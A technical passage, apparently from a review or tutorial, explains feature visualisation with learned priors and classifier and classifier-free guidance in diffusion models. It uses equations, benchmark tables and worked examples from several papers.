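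The best version still gave much more varied cardoons than the earlier search. The variety is very unlikely to have come from the noise, because the earlier search kept returning the same image even with the same noise. According to the paper, the only difference was the prior on the codes. To apply this prior, the method encoded and decoded the current code, then moved it slightly towards the result. When ε₁, the weight on this move, was small, the images changed quickly from step to step. When it was large, they became generic rather than specific to the class, like the spotted animals at large λ. Although the theory is about sampling, the best-looking images came from a procedure much closer to maximisation.

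(The paper also recommends the gradient of log confidence over that of the logit, and suggests that the factor p(c|x) spoiled earlier attempts to maximise the probability itself.)

Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud at the University of Toronto tested proper sampling on the same generator. *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference* compares three ways of using log p(c|G(z)) + log p(z), where p(z) is a normal distribution over codes. The first increases this sum in steps and clips the code after each one. The second, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), adds noise of the correct size to every step, then accepts or rejects the new code by a rule that corrects for the finite step size. The third, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the code momentum so that it can move further before each decision to accept or reject.

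Maximisation without clipping gave over-saturated images after the usual 200 steps, but not after several thousand. Both samplers gave natural-looking images without clipping, but took 6,000 steps. The samples contained more of an object's surroundings, such as a sunset behind a beacon or other make-up next to a lipstick. Xu and colleagues scored realism by averaging the log probability of "real" from a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones.

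| Method | Average log probability of being real |
|---|---|
| Maximisation with clipping | −6.00 |
| MALA with clipping | −5.53 |
| MALA | −9.79 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | −7.96 |

MALA and clipped maximisation differ by 3.79, a factor of 44 in probability, although Xu and colleagues call these values very close. Even −5.53 corresponds to a probability of only 0.4%. The evidence for greater variety is a small selection of pictures. MALA with clipping scored best, but it no longer samples from the stated distribution.

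Sampling codes has one clear theoretical advantage over maximising over them. Maximising finds the most likely code, which can produce an image other than the most likely one, although Xu and colleagues write as if the two were the same. The peak of the weight distribution moved for the same reason when the biologist changed from kilograms to logarithms. Sampling avoids this problem because turning each sampled code into an image gives a valid sample of images.

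### Matching the features of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximisation altogether. Their method looks for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real images. For a class, the references are randomly chosen photographs of that class. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the reference photographs through the network and record each channel's activations at all positions. (A channel is a map of where in the image one feature occurs.) Sort the values for each photograph and average the sorted lists.
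2. Run the current image through the network and rank its activations in the same channel.
3. Set the target for its highest activation to the highest value in the averaged list, the target for its second highest to the second value, and so on.
4. Add up the squared differences from the targets over several layers, together with small penalties on total variation and the squared norm, and change the pixels to reduce the total.

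Suppose a channel for goldfish eyes has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 at four positions, and the averaged list is 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The targets for the four positions are then 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss leaves the strongest eye unchanged and suppresses the other two. A search on the logit might well keep all three, much as the fooling images repeated their features. The sorted lists contain no positions, so this channel's targets don't require the eye to be on the head. That may be one reason VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, though Görgün and colleagues found the same trouble with every method they tried.

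They compared VITAL with MACO, with Olah and co-authors' Fourier method, and with DeepInversion, which combines the logit with a penalty on feature statistics. The table shows how often the visualised network assigned the class images to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, did the same.

| Method | ResNet50 | CLIP, on images for ResNet50 | ViT-L-32 | CLIP, on images for ViT-L-32 |
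|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% | | 65.8% |

The low figures for MACO and the Fourier method in the first column are striking because both methods maximised the target class's logit in that same network. Görgün and colleagues attribute the low figures to irrelevant features that mislead the network. Such features may also have raised another class's logit even more than the target class's.

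On ResNet50, DeepInversion had a better FID (35.8) than VITAL (58.8) or MACO (361). This FID compared images using ResNet50's own late features, which favours methods that match feature statistics. On CLIP, a more independent measure, VITAL did far better than the other two and almost as well as real photographs. The results of a user study with 58 participants also favoured VITAL.

VITAL produces a recognisable composite of the class, but its loss contains no class score, so the image doesn't show what raises the classifier's confidence. Like a sample from a generative model, its picture of a waterbird will tend to include water if the matched channels respond to water, whether or not the class output does. VITAL is therefore closer to likelihood than to confidence, and uses the classifier only for the features in which it compares images.

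Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by weighting activations by their relevance. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a unit's output backwards and divides it among the earlier activations that contributed to it. In one example, both the ear and the background activate the layer that feeds an ear-detecting unit, but only the ear has high relevance, so the weighting removes the background from the target. But for the main class images, they matched plain activations and reported relevance weighting only as an additional experiment.

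### Using a diffusion model as the realism term

Diffusion models now provide much better estimates of the score of photographs than the denoisers of 2016. *DEXTER* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, indirectly. It leaves the model unchanged and optimises a text prompt so that the resulting image activates a chosen class or inner unit of a classifier. The method can only find images that some prompt describes.

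Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that many features inside a vision network have no good description in words. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds the unit's gradient to the diffusion process directly. They begin by asking which distribution of images best represents a unit. It should excite the unit to some average level m, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness, the answer is

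q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where s(x) is the unit's activation and β is whatever value gives the required average. With β = 0 this is the distribution of natural images, and as β grows, it concentrates on the images with the highest activation.

A common alternative is to collect the dataset images that activate the unit most, which cuts off the natural distribution at a threshold. If activations follow N(0, 1) and the required average is 2, exponential weighting shifts the distribution to N(2, 1), a divergence of 2 nats from the original. A cut-off must discard everything below 1.57 to reach the same average, and its divergence is 2.84 nats. Zhou and colleagues add that, for rare features, most of the remaining images lie just above the threshold, so a slightly different threshold can change the selection.

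EnergyDPS starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model uses its score to estimate the clean image, and the program takes an ordinary denoising step with fresh noise. It then computes the unit's activation on the estimated clean image and moves the noisy image in the direction that would increase that activation. The examined network therefore never has to process a noisy image, and neither network needs retraining. Zhou and colleagues argue that the procedure samples from q under mild conditions. In practice it is approximate, because it uses the activation of one estimated clean image instead of an average over all the clean images that the noisy one could come from.

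One test compared EnergyDPS, MACO and a prompt-based method called DiffExplainer on 100 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3, a large vision network, rather than on class outputs. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once.) The three methods were tuned to similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On a second, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer both scored about 6.8, ahead of MACO at 4.5. Matching the activations makes this a fair comparison of image quality, but a diffusion model produces good-looking images of anything, so we can't judge from quality whether the images represent the feature.

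### Does the classifier use what the picture shows?

The main objection to every strong prior is that the realism term alone decides what the image contains wherever the class evidence does not favour one option over another. For example, a generator trained on photographs may put grass around a lawn mower whether or not the classifier's unit responds to grass. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless suggest that if an image synthesised for "lawn mower" includes grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to it. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the contributions of the classifier and a learned prior, and they designed MACO to depend on as little prior knowledge as possible.

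A prior can also hide a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier gives full confidence to coloured dots on a black background, a diffusion model will rarely draw them, and someone who sees only the diffusion model's images will think the classifier is more reliable than it is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that affect the classifier's output.

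One way to test a prior is to keep it fixed and change the classifier. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. For the first network's copies they cut each image into quarters and shuffled the quarters, for the second's they swapped the colour channels, and for the third's they blurred the images. With the same generator as the prior, the units for ordinary classes gave ordinary pictures, and the units for altered classes gave cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred ones. So the generator can produce unnatural images when the classifier has been trained on them, and the coherent shapes in the ordinary pictures don't come from the generator alone.

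In another experiment, they took five classes whose generated images had shown only fragments, such as patches of fur for the tabby cat. From each class, they moved the few photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into a separate class, then trained a new network. Images generated for the new classes showed whole school buses and standing terriers, while those for the remaining photographs still showed fragments. In the original data, only 2% of school bus photographs and 3% of tabby photographs were standard views, compared with 31% for table lamps, whose generated image had shown a complete lamp from the start. The fragments were therefore due to the training photographs, not a weakness of the generator.

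Both experiments test broad properties such as colour and layout, not whether the classifier uses the grass in a particular picture. In the same paper, networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, with validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, gave worse pictures than a fully trained network with 57.4%, but the pictures were still recognisable. Even a poor classifier can produce recognisable pictures with a strong prior, so recognisability is weak evidence that a classifier is good.

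The reverse test keeps the classifier and changes the prior. Grass that appears with a generator but not with MACO or a robustness penalty is suspect. However, two priors learned from similar photographs can share the same biases, so grass that appears with both may still come from the photographs. EnergyDPS allows a related check, because it can change an image a great deal while the activation stays about the same. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective, agreement with a fixed text prompt, and raised it from 4 to 41 while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The pictures changed completely, so the activation had not determined the features that differed between them.

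The most direct way to test a single detail is to edit it out. For example, one can replace the grass with pavement, leave the lawn mower untouched and run the classifier again. If confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the classifier hardly relied on the grass, and the prior probably supplied it. If confidence falls to 0.40, the classifier depends on the grass. Several replacements are better than one, because a clumsy edit can itself be an unusual input, and the network may respond to it for reasons unrelated to grass.

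## How does guided sampling combine confidence with likelihood?

Feature visualisation adds a realism term to a classifier's evidence and usually searches for a single best image. Guided sampling combines the same two quantities but draws random images, so it can produce many different images of one class. It uses a diffusion model for realism and adds evidence for the class at every denoising step, with an adjustable weight. With perfect networks and a weight of 1, the images are random draws from p(x|c). Higher weights favour images that a classifier assigns to the class with higher probability.

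### How a diffusion model draws an image

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes Gaussian noise into photographs, at levels from barely visible to overwhelming, and adjusts the network to predict the noise in each mixture. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the mixture, the prediction also gives the score:

∇ log p_t(x) ≈ −(predicted noise) / σ

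Here p_t is the density of images at noise level t. The Plug and Play paper used the same relation, written in terms of the denoised image instead of the noise.

At each sampling step, the program uses the network's prediction to compute a mean μ, then draws a slightly less noisy image from a normal distribution with that mean and a small variance. After a few hundred steps, no noise is left. If the network was trained on photographs without labels, the final images are approximate draws from p(x). A class-conditional model also takes the label c as an input, and its final images are approximate draws from p(x|c).

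### Adding a classifier's gradient

Bayes' rule holds at every noise level:

log p_t(x|c) = log p_t(x) + log p_t(c|x) − log p(c)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

∇ log p_t(x|c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c|x)

The class-conditional score is therefore the unconditional score plus the gradient of log confidence. This means that an unconditional diffusion model and a classifier can together sample from the likelihood, although neither of them represents it alone. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, scaled this idea up to ImageNet. Their method, classifier guidance, works as follows:

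1. Start with an image of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute the mean μ and the variances Σ of the next, slightly less noisy image.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the classifier's log confidence in the class with respect to the current noisy image.
4. Draw the next image from N(μ + sΣg, Σ), where s is a scale chosen by the user.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

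The shift in step 4 comes from multiplying the diffusion model's normal distribution by the classifier's confidence. Over a small step, log confidence is almost a straight line with slope g. A normal distribution multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is Σg further along. For a pixel with mean 0.5, variance 0.01 and slope 2, the mean moves to 0.52. (Some samplers add no random noise during denoising. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol subtract σg from the predicted noise instead.)

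The formula requires p_t(c|x), the probability of the class given the noisy image, which can differ greatly from the confidence of an ordinary classifier. For example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the two bell curves N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1) turns them into N(1, 10) and N(−1, 10), and the log odds shrink from 2x to 0.2x. At x = 3 the correct confidence in A is then 0.65, but a classifier trained on clean data would give 0.9975. Its log odds would also rise ten times too steeply.

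Images at the early sampling steps also look like static, and an ordinary classifier's output on static is practically arbitrary. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifiers on images with the same range of noise levels as the diffusion model's training images.

### Confident but unconvincing images

With a scale of s = 1, the algorithm follows Bayes' rule, apart from a small error due to finite steps. Dhariwal and Nichol tried this with an unconditional ImageNet model. The classifier gave the finished images a confidence of about 50% in the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. Larger scales raised the confidence to nearly 100% and made the images look like the class. For the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the pictures were unconvincing at a scale of 1 but recognisable as corgis at a scale of 10.

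An average confidence of 50% isn't a fault in itself. In the example with two bell curves, random members of A average only 0.78, because some resemble members of B. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a confidence of 50% for a corgi implies strong evidence by the classifier's measure, and people could see little of that evidence. As with the fooling images, the classifier must have been responding partly to something that people don't recognise as the class.

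Dhariwal and Nichol also measured the effect with FID, precision and recall. To compute FID, a program runs many generated and real images through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and records the activations of a late layer. It summarises each set by its mean and covariance, then calculates a distance between the two normal distributions with those values. With a single feature, this distance is

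(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. If the generated images have the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the distance is 0.25. A lack of variety therefore makes FID worse even if each image is realistic.

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy, so it measures fidelity. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, so it measures diversity. All three measures pool the classes, so they don't directly check whether an image shows the requested class.

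The table gives results for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The guidance strength γ is the total weight on class evidence. A class-conditional model without a classifier has γ = 1, and a classifier with scale s adds s to γ.

| Diffusion model | Classifier scale | γ | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
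| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

If the networks were perfect, an unconditional model guided at scale 1 and an unguided class-conditional model would produce the same distribution of images, since γ is 1 for both. But their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, respectively. Guidance at scale 1 made the unconditional model's FID worse than it was without guidance.

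### Why a scale of 1 fails in practice

The derivation assumes that the process that adds noise is the same with and without the label. This is true by construction, because a program that adds noise to a photograph never uses the label. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, doubt that the assumption always holds. They found differences between guided and class-conditional models in one-dimensional tests, but since the assumption does hold, these differences must come from imperfect networks and a limited number of steps.

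Their tests provide good evidence that the classifier matters. They guided one unconditional model towards either of two narrow bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, always starting from the same noise. At guidance scale 1, with a linear classifier, a noticeable share of the samples for one class ended up in the other. Changing only the classifier, to a nonlinear one, produced very different sampling paths.

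A classifier can also have accurate probabilities and useless gradients. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the log odds in the bell-curve example changes them by at most 0.001, which no accuracy test would detect, but it changes their slope by up to 10, when the correct slope is 2. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) constructs a sequence of such classifiers, whose cross-entropy approaches the best possible value while the error in their gradients grows without limit.

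Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true posterior, the mean squared error of its gradient is at most roughly proportional to the number of dimensions times the square root of the excess cross-entropy. Guaranteeing that this error is ten times smaller using the bound requires an excess cross-entropy a hundred times smaller. They show that the bound can't be improved in general, and recommend choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy. This agrees with experience in feature visualisation, where robust classifiers gave better images.

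In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment, however, the gradients must have been of some use, because a scale of 1 greatly improved the class-conditional model. That model already receives the label, so the classifier only has to refine its images. With an unconditional model, the classifier has to supply all the information about the class, and its gradients may have been too weak for that. If a gradient pointed in the right direction but was only a tenth of the correct length, a scale of 10 would fix it exactly. But recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at scale 10, so the larger scale probably did more than compensate for weak gradients.

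The unconditional model probably also contributed to the problem. Its unguided images had a worse FID than the class-conditional model's, and a classifier can only steer sampling towards good corgis if the diffusion model can generate them. Dhariwal and Nichol didn't separate the two causes. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reused their unconditional model and classifier and also found that images made with weak guidance showed too little of the intended class. Images looked best at a scale of 5, and larger scales introduced visual oddities.

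### Fidelity against diversity

For the class-conditional model, more guidance always raised precision and lowered recall. FID depends on both, so it was best at an intermediate strength. At γ = 11 the images were more faithful than at γ = 2, but recall was 0.32, half its value without guidance.

When recall halves, many ordinary members of the class no longer appear. Dhariwal and Nichol illustrate this kind of loss by comparing their guided model, at γ = 2, with BigGAN-deep, an older generator whose recall was only 0.28. The guided model produced close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and tench (a kind of fish) without a person holding them, all of which were missing from BigGAN-deep's images. An image of an angler with a tench may be the most typical one, but a set that contains only such images misrepresents the class.

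### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance requires an extra network trained on noisy images, and it follows that network's gradient, as a search for fooling images does. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raise the concern that it might improve FID partly by exploiting classifiers, since FID itself depends on one. They removed the classifier by applying Bayes' rule in reverse:

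∇ log p_t(c|x) = ∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x)

The gradient of log confidence is the difference between two scores, and diffusion models can estimate both. Substituting the difference into the guided score gives

guided score = ∇ log p_t(x) + γ [∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x)]

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the formula reduces to the class-conditional score. Above 1 it extrapolates beyond that score in the direction the label changed the prediction. For example, if the network predicts noise of 0.2 for one pixel without the label and 0.5 with it, the guided prediction is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 1.1 at γ = 3.

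One network can make both predictions. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the label with a blank at random, so the network also learned to denoise without it. Blanking the label for 10% or 20% of the images worked about equally well, while 50% gave worse results. During sampling, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the label and once with the blank, and combines the predictions.

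Papers measure guidance on different scales. Ho and Salimans use w for the extra weight, so γ = 1 + w and their w = 0 means no guidance. Zhao and Schwing's w equals γ. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) also uses 1 for no guidance, and attributes this convention to an earlier paper by Saharia and co-authors. A "guidance scale of 1" can therefore mean γ = 1 or γ = 2, depending on the paper.

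The next table shows Ho and Salimans' results for ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps. The Inception score is high if a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes.

| γ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception score keeps rising with γ, as expected, because confident classifications raise it. FID is best with only a little extra guidance. At γ = 5, FID is about three times as bad as without guidance. The individual images look clear, but they are less varied, and Ho and Salimans note that strongly guided images tend to have saturated colours.

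These gains can't come from attacking a classifier in the usual way, because no classifier gradient was involved. Ho and Salimans also note that the difference between two imperfect predictions needn't be the gradient of any classifier. The formula is exact only for true scores, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that a classifier derived from two approximate generative models is good.

### The tilted distribution

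People often describe guidance as sampling from the tilted distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^γ

though this is only approximately true for γ other than 1. By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(c|x) equals p(x|c) p(c), so we can also write

q(x) ∝ p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ−1)

When γ = 1, the confidence factor equals 1, so the tilted distribution is the likelihood. When γ is greater than 1, this factor is a power of the classifier's confidence, and it multiplies the probability of each member of the class.

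The two species from the first example show how this changes the mix. Each entry is the share of draws for species A that have the marking.

| γ | Stripes | Spots | Crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 3% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.03% | 17% |
| 20 | 23% | practically 0% | 77% |

Moderate guidance removes most of the spotted animals, which are common in A but look more like B's. Stripes become more frequent because they are common and fairly distinctive. Very strong guidance produces mainly crested animals, as maximising confidence did. At γ = 3, nearly every draw is recognisable as an A, but too few have spots, which 39% of real A's have.

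For the two bell curves, the tilted distribution for A peaks at Chen and colleagues' exaggerated stereotype when their classifier term has weight γ − 1 relative to the density term. The peak moves away from A's mean slowly as γ grows.

| γ | Peak | Standard deviation | Average confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Unlike confidence alone, the tilted distribution always has a peak at a finite x, because A's bell curve falls off faster than any fixed power of the confidence can rise. Even at γ = 10, the peak is less than one standard deviation from A's mean.

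Maximising log p(c|x) + λ log p(x), as in feature visualisation, finds the peak of the tilted distribution with γ = 1/λ. Guidance draws random images instead, which avoids the problems with using the peak.

Guidance raises the confidence to a power and leaves the density unchanged. Sampling from p(x|c)^γ instead would concentrate draws around the most likely members of the class. According to Ho and Salimans, Dhariwal and Nichol found that simple attempts at this, such as multiplying the score by a constant or adding less noise during sampling, gave blurry, low-quality images. This fits the finding that the densest images are often plain or blurry. Draws from p(x|c)^γ would also depend on how we encode the input, unlike draws from the tilted distribution.

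### How much do the newest models gain?

Guidance used to improve FID greatly. The largest Diffusion Transformer in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) had an FID of 9.62 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels without guidance and 2.27 with guidance at γ = 1.5. *Dynamic Diffusion Transformer* (2024), which follows the original work's settings, uses γ = 1.5 to measure FID but γ = 4.0 for the pictures it displays. The pictures in such papers are therefore more strongly guided and less varied than the samples used to measure FID.

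If guidance improves a model's FID, that is a sign the model is flawed. FID compares generated images with real ones, so a perfect class-conditional model would have its best FID at γ = 1, because a tilt could only move its images away from the real distribution. With an imperfect model, the tilt can remove bad images. Suppose 30% of a model's goldfish images are garbled and get a confidence of 0.2, while the rest get 0.9. At γ = 2 the garbled share drops to 9%, which can easily outweigh the loss of some unusual but genuine goldfish.

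The gain from guidance has become smaller as models have improved. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it, a reduction of 25%, compared with 76% for the Diffusion Transformer. *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026) reports an FID of 2.22 without guidance, slightly better than the Diffusion Transformer with it.

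The gain also depends on the encoding in which a model generates images. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares models that produce an image piece by piece in several encodings. Guidance improved FID from 43.60 to 8.70 for pixels and from 15.98 to 3.19 for the compressed encoding that many diffusion models use. For features from DINOv2, every form of guidance it tried made FID worse. (These figures come from 10,000 images each, so they aren't comparable with FIDs from the usual 50,000.)

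Some of the best recent models need no guidance during sampling. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network that produces an image in a single step. Its best FID, 1.54, came at the setting that corresponds to no guidance. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reaches an FID of 1.11 without guidance during sampling, using a model trained to imitate a slower diffusion model in a few steps. Deng and colleagues list an FID of 1.42 for the same kind of slower model with guidance. The 1.11 is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest FID among the saved versions of the network.

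A model that samples without guidance may still have learned with a classifier's help. During training, Deng and colleagues compare generated and real images in the feature space of another network. Training that network further as a classifier improved FID from 4.28 to 3.36 in one of their smaller tests. The few-step model was also trained against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell its images from real ones. Training can thus supply information that guidance would otherwise add at each sampling step.

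These results favour a strong class-conditional model with γ at or just above 1 for generating random members of a class. Earlier models already had their best FID near that setting, at 1.1 and 1.3 for Ho and Salimans' two image sizes and about 1.3 for the hourglass transformer. A higher γ is still useful for making each picture unmistakable, but the pictures will then show less of the class's variety.

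## What does strong guidance do to the samples?

Guided sampling with γ above 1 doesn't, in general, draw from the tilted distribution. For the two bell curves, that distribution stays close to A's mean even at γ = 10, but guided samples land much further from that mean, even with perfect networks.

### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

To draw from a distribution, a diffusion sampler needs that distribution's score at every noise level. For the tilted distribution, this means tilting the distribution of clean images, adding noise and then taking the score. Guidance instead adds noise to ordinary images first and then tilts the noisy distributions, which generally gives a different score at every noise level above zero.

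*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example with Gaussian distributions. Inputs overall follow N(0, 2), and inputs that meet the condition follow N(0, 1). Tilting with γ = 3 gives N(0, 0.5), and then adding noise of variance 1 raises the variance to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives N(0, 3) and N(0, 2), and tilting these gives a variance of only 1.2. Guidance tilts the noisy distributions, so its target at this noise level is too narrow.

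The error accumulates over the noise levels, and its size depends on the sampler. A random sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while a deterministic one adds none after the start. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. The table shows the final variances with guidance, assuming exact scores and very small steps.

| γ | Tilted distribution | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
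|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

At high γ, the random sampler's variance is about half what it should be. The deterministic sampler's variance halves each time γ increases by one, so at γ = 10 its samples have almost no variety.

*What does guidance do?* gives an even simpler case. Suppose every A lies between 1 and 2 on some scale, and every B between −2 and −1. The classifier gives every A a probability of 1, so tilting by p(A|x)^γ changes nothing. Guidance still makes the samples gather near 2, because it follows the classifier's gradient on noisy inputs. Noise blurs the two classes into each other, so a noisy input at 1.9 is more likely to be an A than one at 1.2, and the gradient points away from B.

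### A prediction and a correction

Bradley and Nakkiran also describe what the random sampler does instead. Write s_c for the class-conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one. The guided score can be split into two halves:

γ s_c + (1 − γ) s_u = ½ s_c + ½ [(2γ − 1) s_c + (2 − 2γ) s_u]

The first half, called the prediction, is what a deterministic sampler needs for one step of plain class-conditional denoising. The second half, together with the fresh noise, is the correction, a step of Langevin sampling that targets the noisy class distribution tilted with strength 2γ − 1. Guidance at γ = 3 thus alternates between ordinary denoising and a correction toward the distribution tilted with strength 5. The two descriptions are equivalent when the steps are infinitely small.

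A single Langevin step moves the image only part of the way to the correction's target, and the target changes with the noise level before the next step. The final distribution therefore depends on how far each correction gets. Bradley and Nakkiran ran the two-part version on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and found that it produced pictures similar to those from ordinary guidance at the strength their theorem prescribes.

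Their account also suggests that samples would get closer to the tilted distribution if the correction were aimed at strength γ and many correction steps were taken at each noise level. But each extra step requires running the network again.

### How far out the samples move

We can compute the deterministic sampler's path numerically for the two bell curves centred at 1 and −1, using exact scores. The table compares the result for class A with the tilted distribution.

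| γ | Tilted: median | Tilted: middle 68% | Guided: median | Guided: middle 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 to 4.1 |

At γ = 10, the median guided sample lies at 3.6, and only about one real A in 200 lies beyond that point. Strong guidance therefore has much of the same problem as maximising confidence, although the samples stay at a finite distance.

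*What does guidance do?* proves that this continues for the same pair of bell curves. When γ is large, nearly all samples lie beyond √(γ − 1). For classes confined to two separate intervals, like the A's between 1 and 2, nearly all samples end up close to the outer edge of their class. They may approach the edge slowly, because the margin in the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√ln(γ − 1). Halving the margin at γ − 1 = 10 requires raising γ − 1 to 10,000.

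Both theorems concern two classes on a line, where each class has an obvious outer side. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to many classes in many dimensions, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud of the same size. They call a class a surface class if some flat boundary through its centre has all the other centres on one side. For such a class, they prove that, from the same starting noise, the deterministic sampler always ends further out with guidance than without it.

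With three classes centred at −2, 0 and 2, the middle one isn't a surface class, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This exception matters less in high dimensions, where every class can be a surface class and confidence can keep rising outwards from every class mean.

Guided samples can move outwards and still stay in the class. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, assume that each class occupies a bounded, convex region. They prove that, with exact scores, guided samples approach the requested class's region at any γ of 1 or more. The result covers random and deterministic samplers and many step schemes. They attribute implausible images to errors in the networks' scores or to steps that are too coarse.

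This agrees with the theorem about intervals, because a sample at the edge of a class still belongs to it. But the theorem is a weak guarantee of typicality, since even a very unusual goldfish lies inside the region of possible goldfish. The theorem also doesn't apply to the bell curves, which never drop to zero and so have no edge.

Score errors can undo even this guarantee. *What does guidance do?* shows that, however small the error, there are classes and flawed scores for which strong enough guidance sends nearly all samples outside the data. The guided path swings past the edge of the class and then returns. While outside, it depends on scores for noisy inputs that were extremely rare in training, and an error in those scores can keep it from returning. The paper's rule of thumb is to choose the highest γ at which samples don't yet swing out and return.

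### Magnified features and the image from zero noise

The results so far treat a class as a single cloud or interval. Real classes contain several kinds of image, such as goldfish in bowls and goldfish in ponds. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula for such a class. They model the class as a mixture of Gaussian clouds with centres μ_k, all equally far from a common centre μ̄, and images in general as a single Gaussian around μ̄. This makes the unconditional distribution simpler than the class. The reverse is true of real data, but they argue that the assumption suits real networks, whose unconditional images are much worse than their class-conditional ones.

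For the deterministic sampler, the guided density is then

p_γ(x|c) = W(x) × Σ_k π_k N(x; μ̄ + γ(μ_k − μ̄), γΣ)

where π_k is the share of each cloud and Σ is the covariance that all the clouds have in common. The sum is the original class with every cloud moved γ times as far from the common centre and its variance multiplied by γ. To produce exactly this magnified class, the sampler would have to start from noise that also had γ times its usual variance. It starts from ordinary noise instead, so starting points near zero are overrepresented. The factor W(x) accounts for this. It is largest for the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, and it shrinks as the starting noise gets larger.

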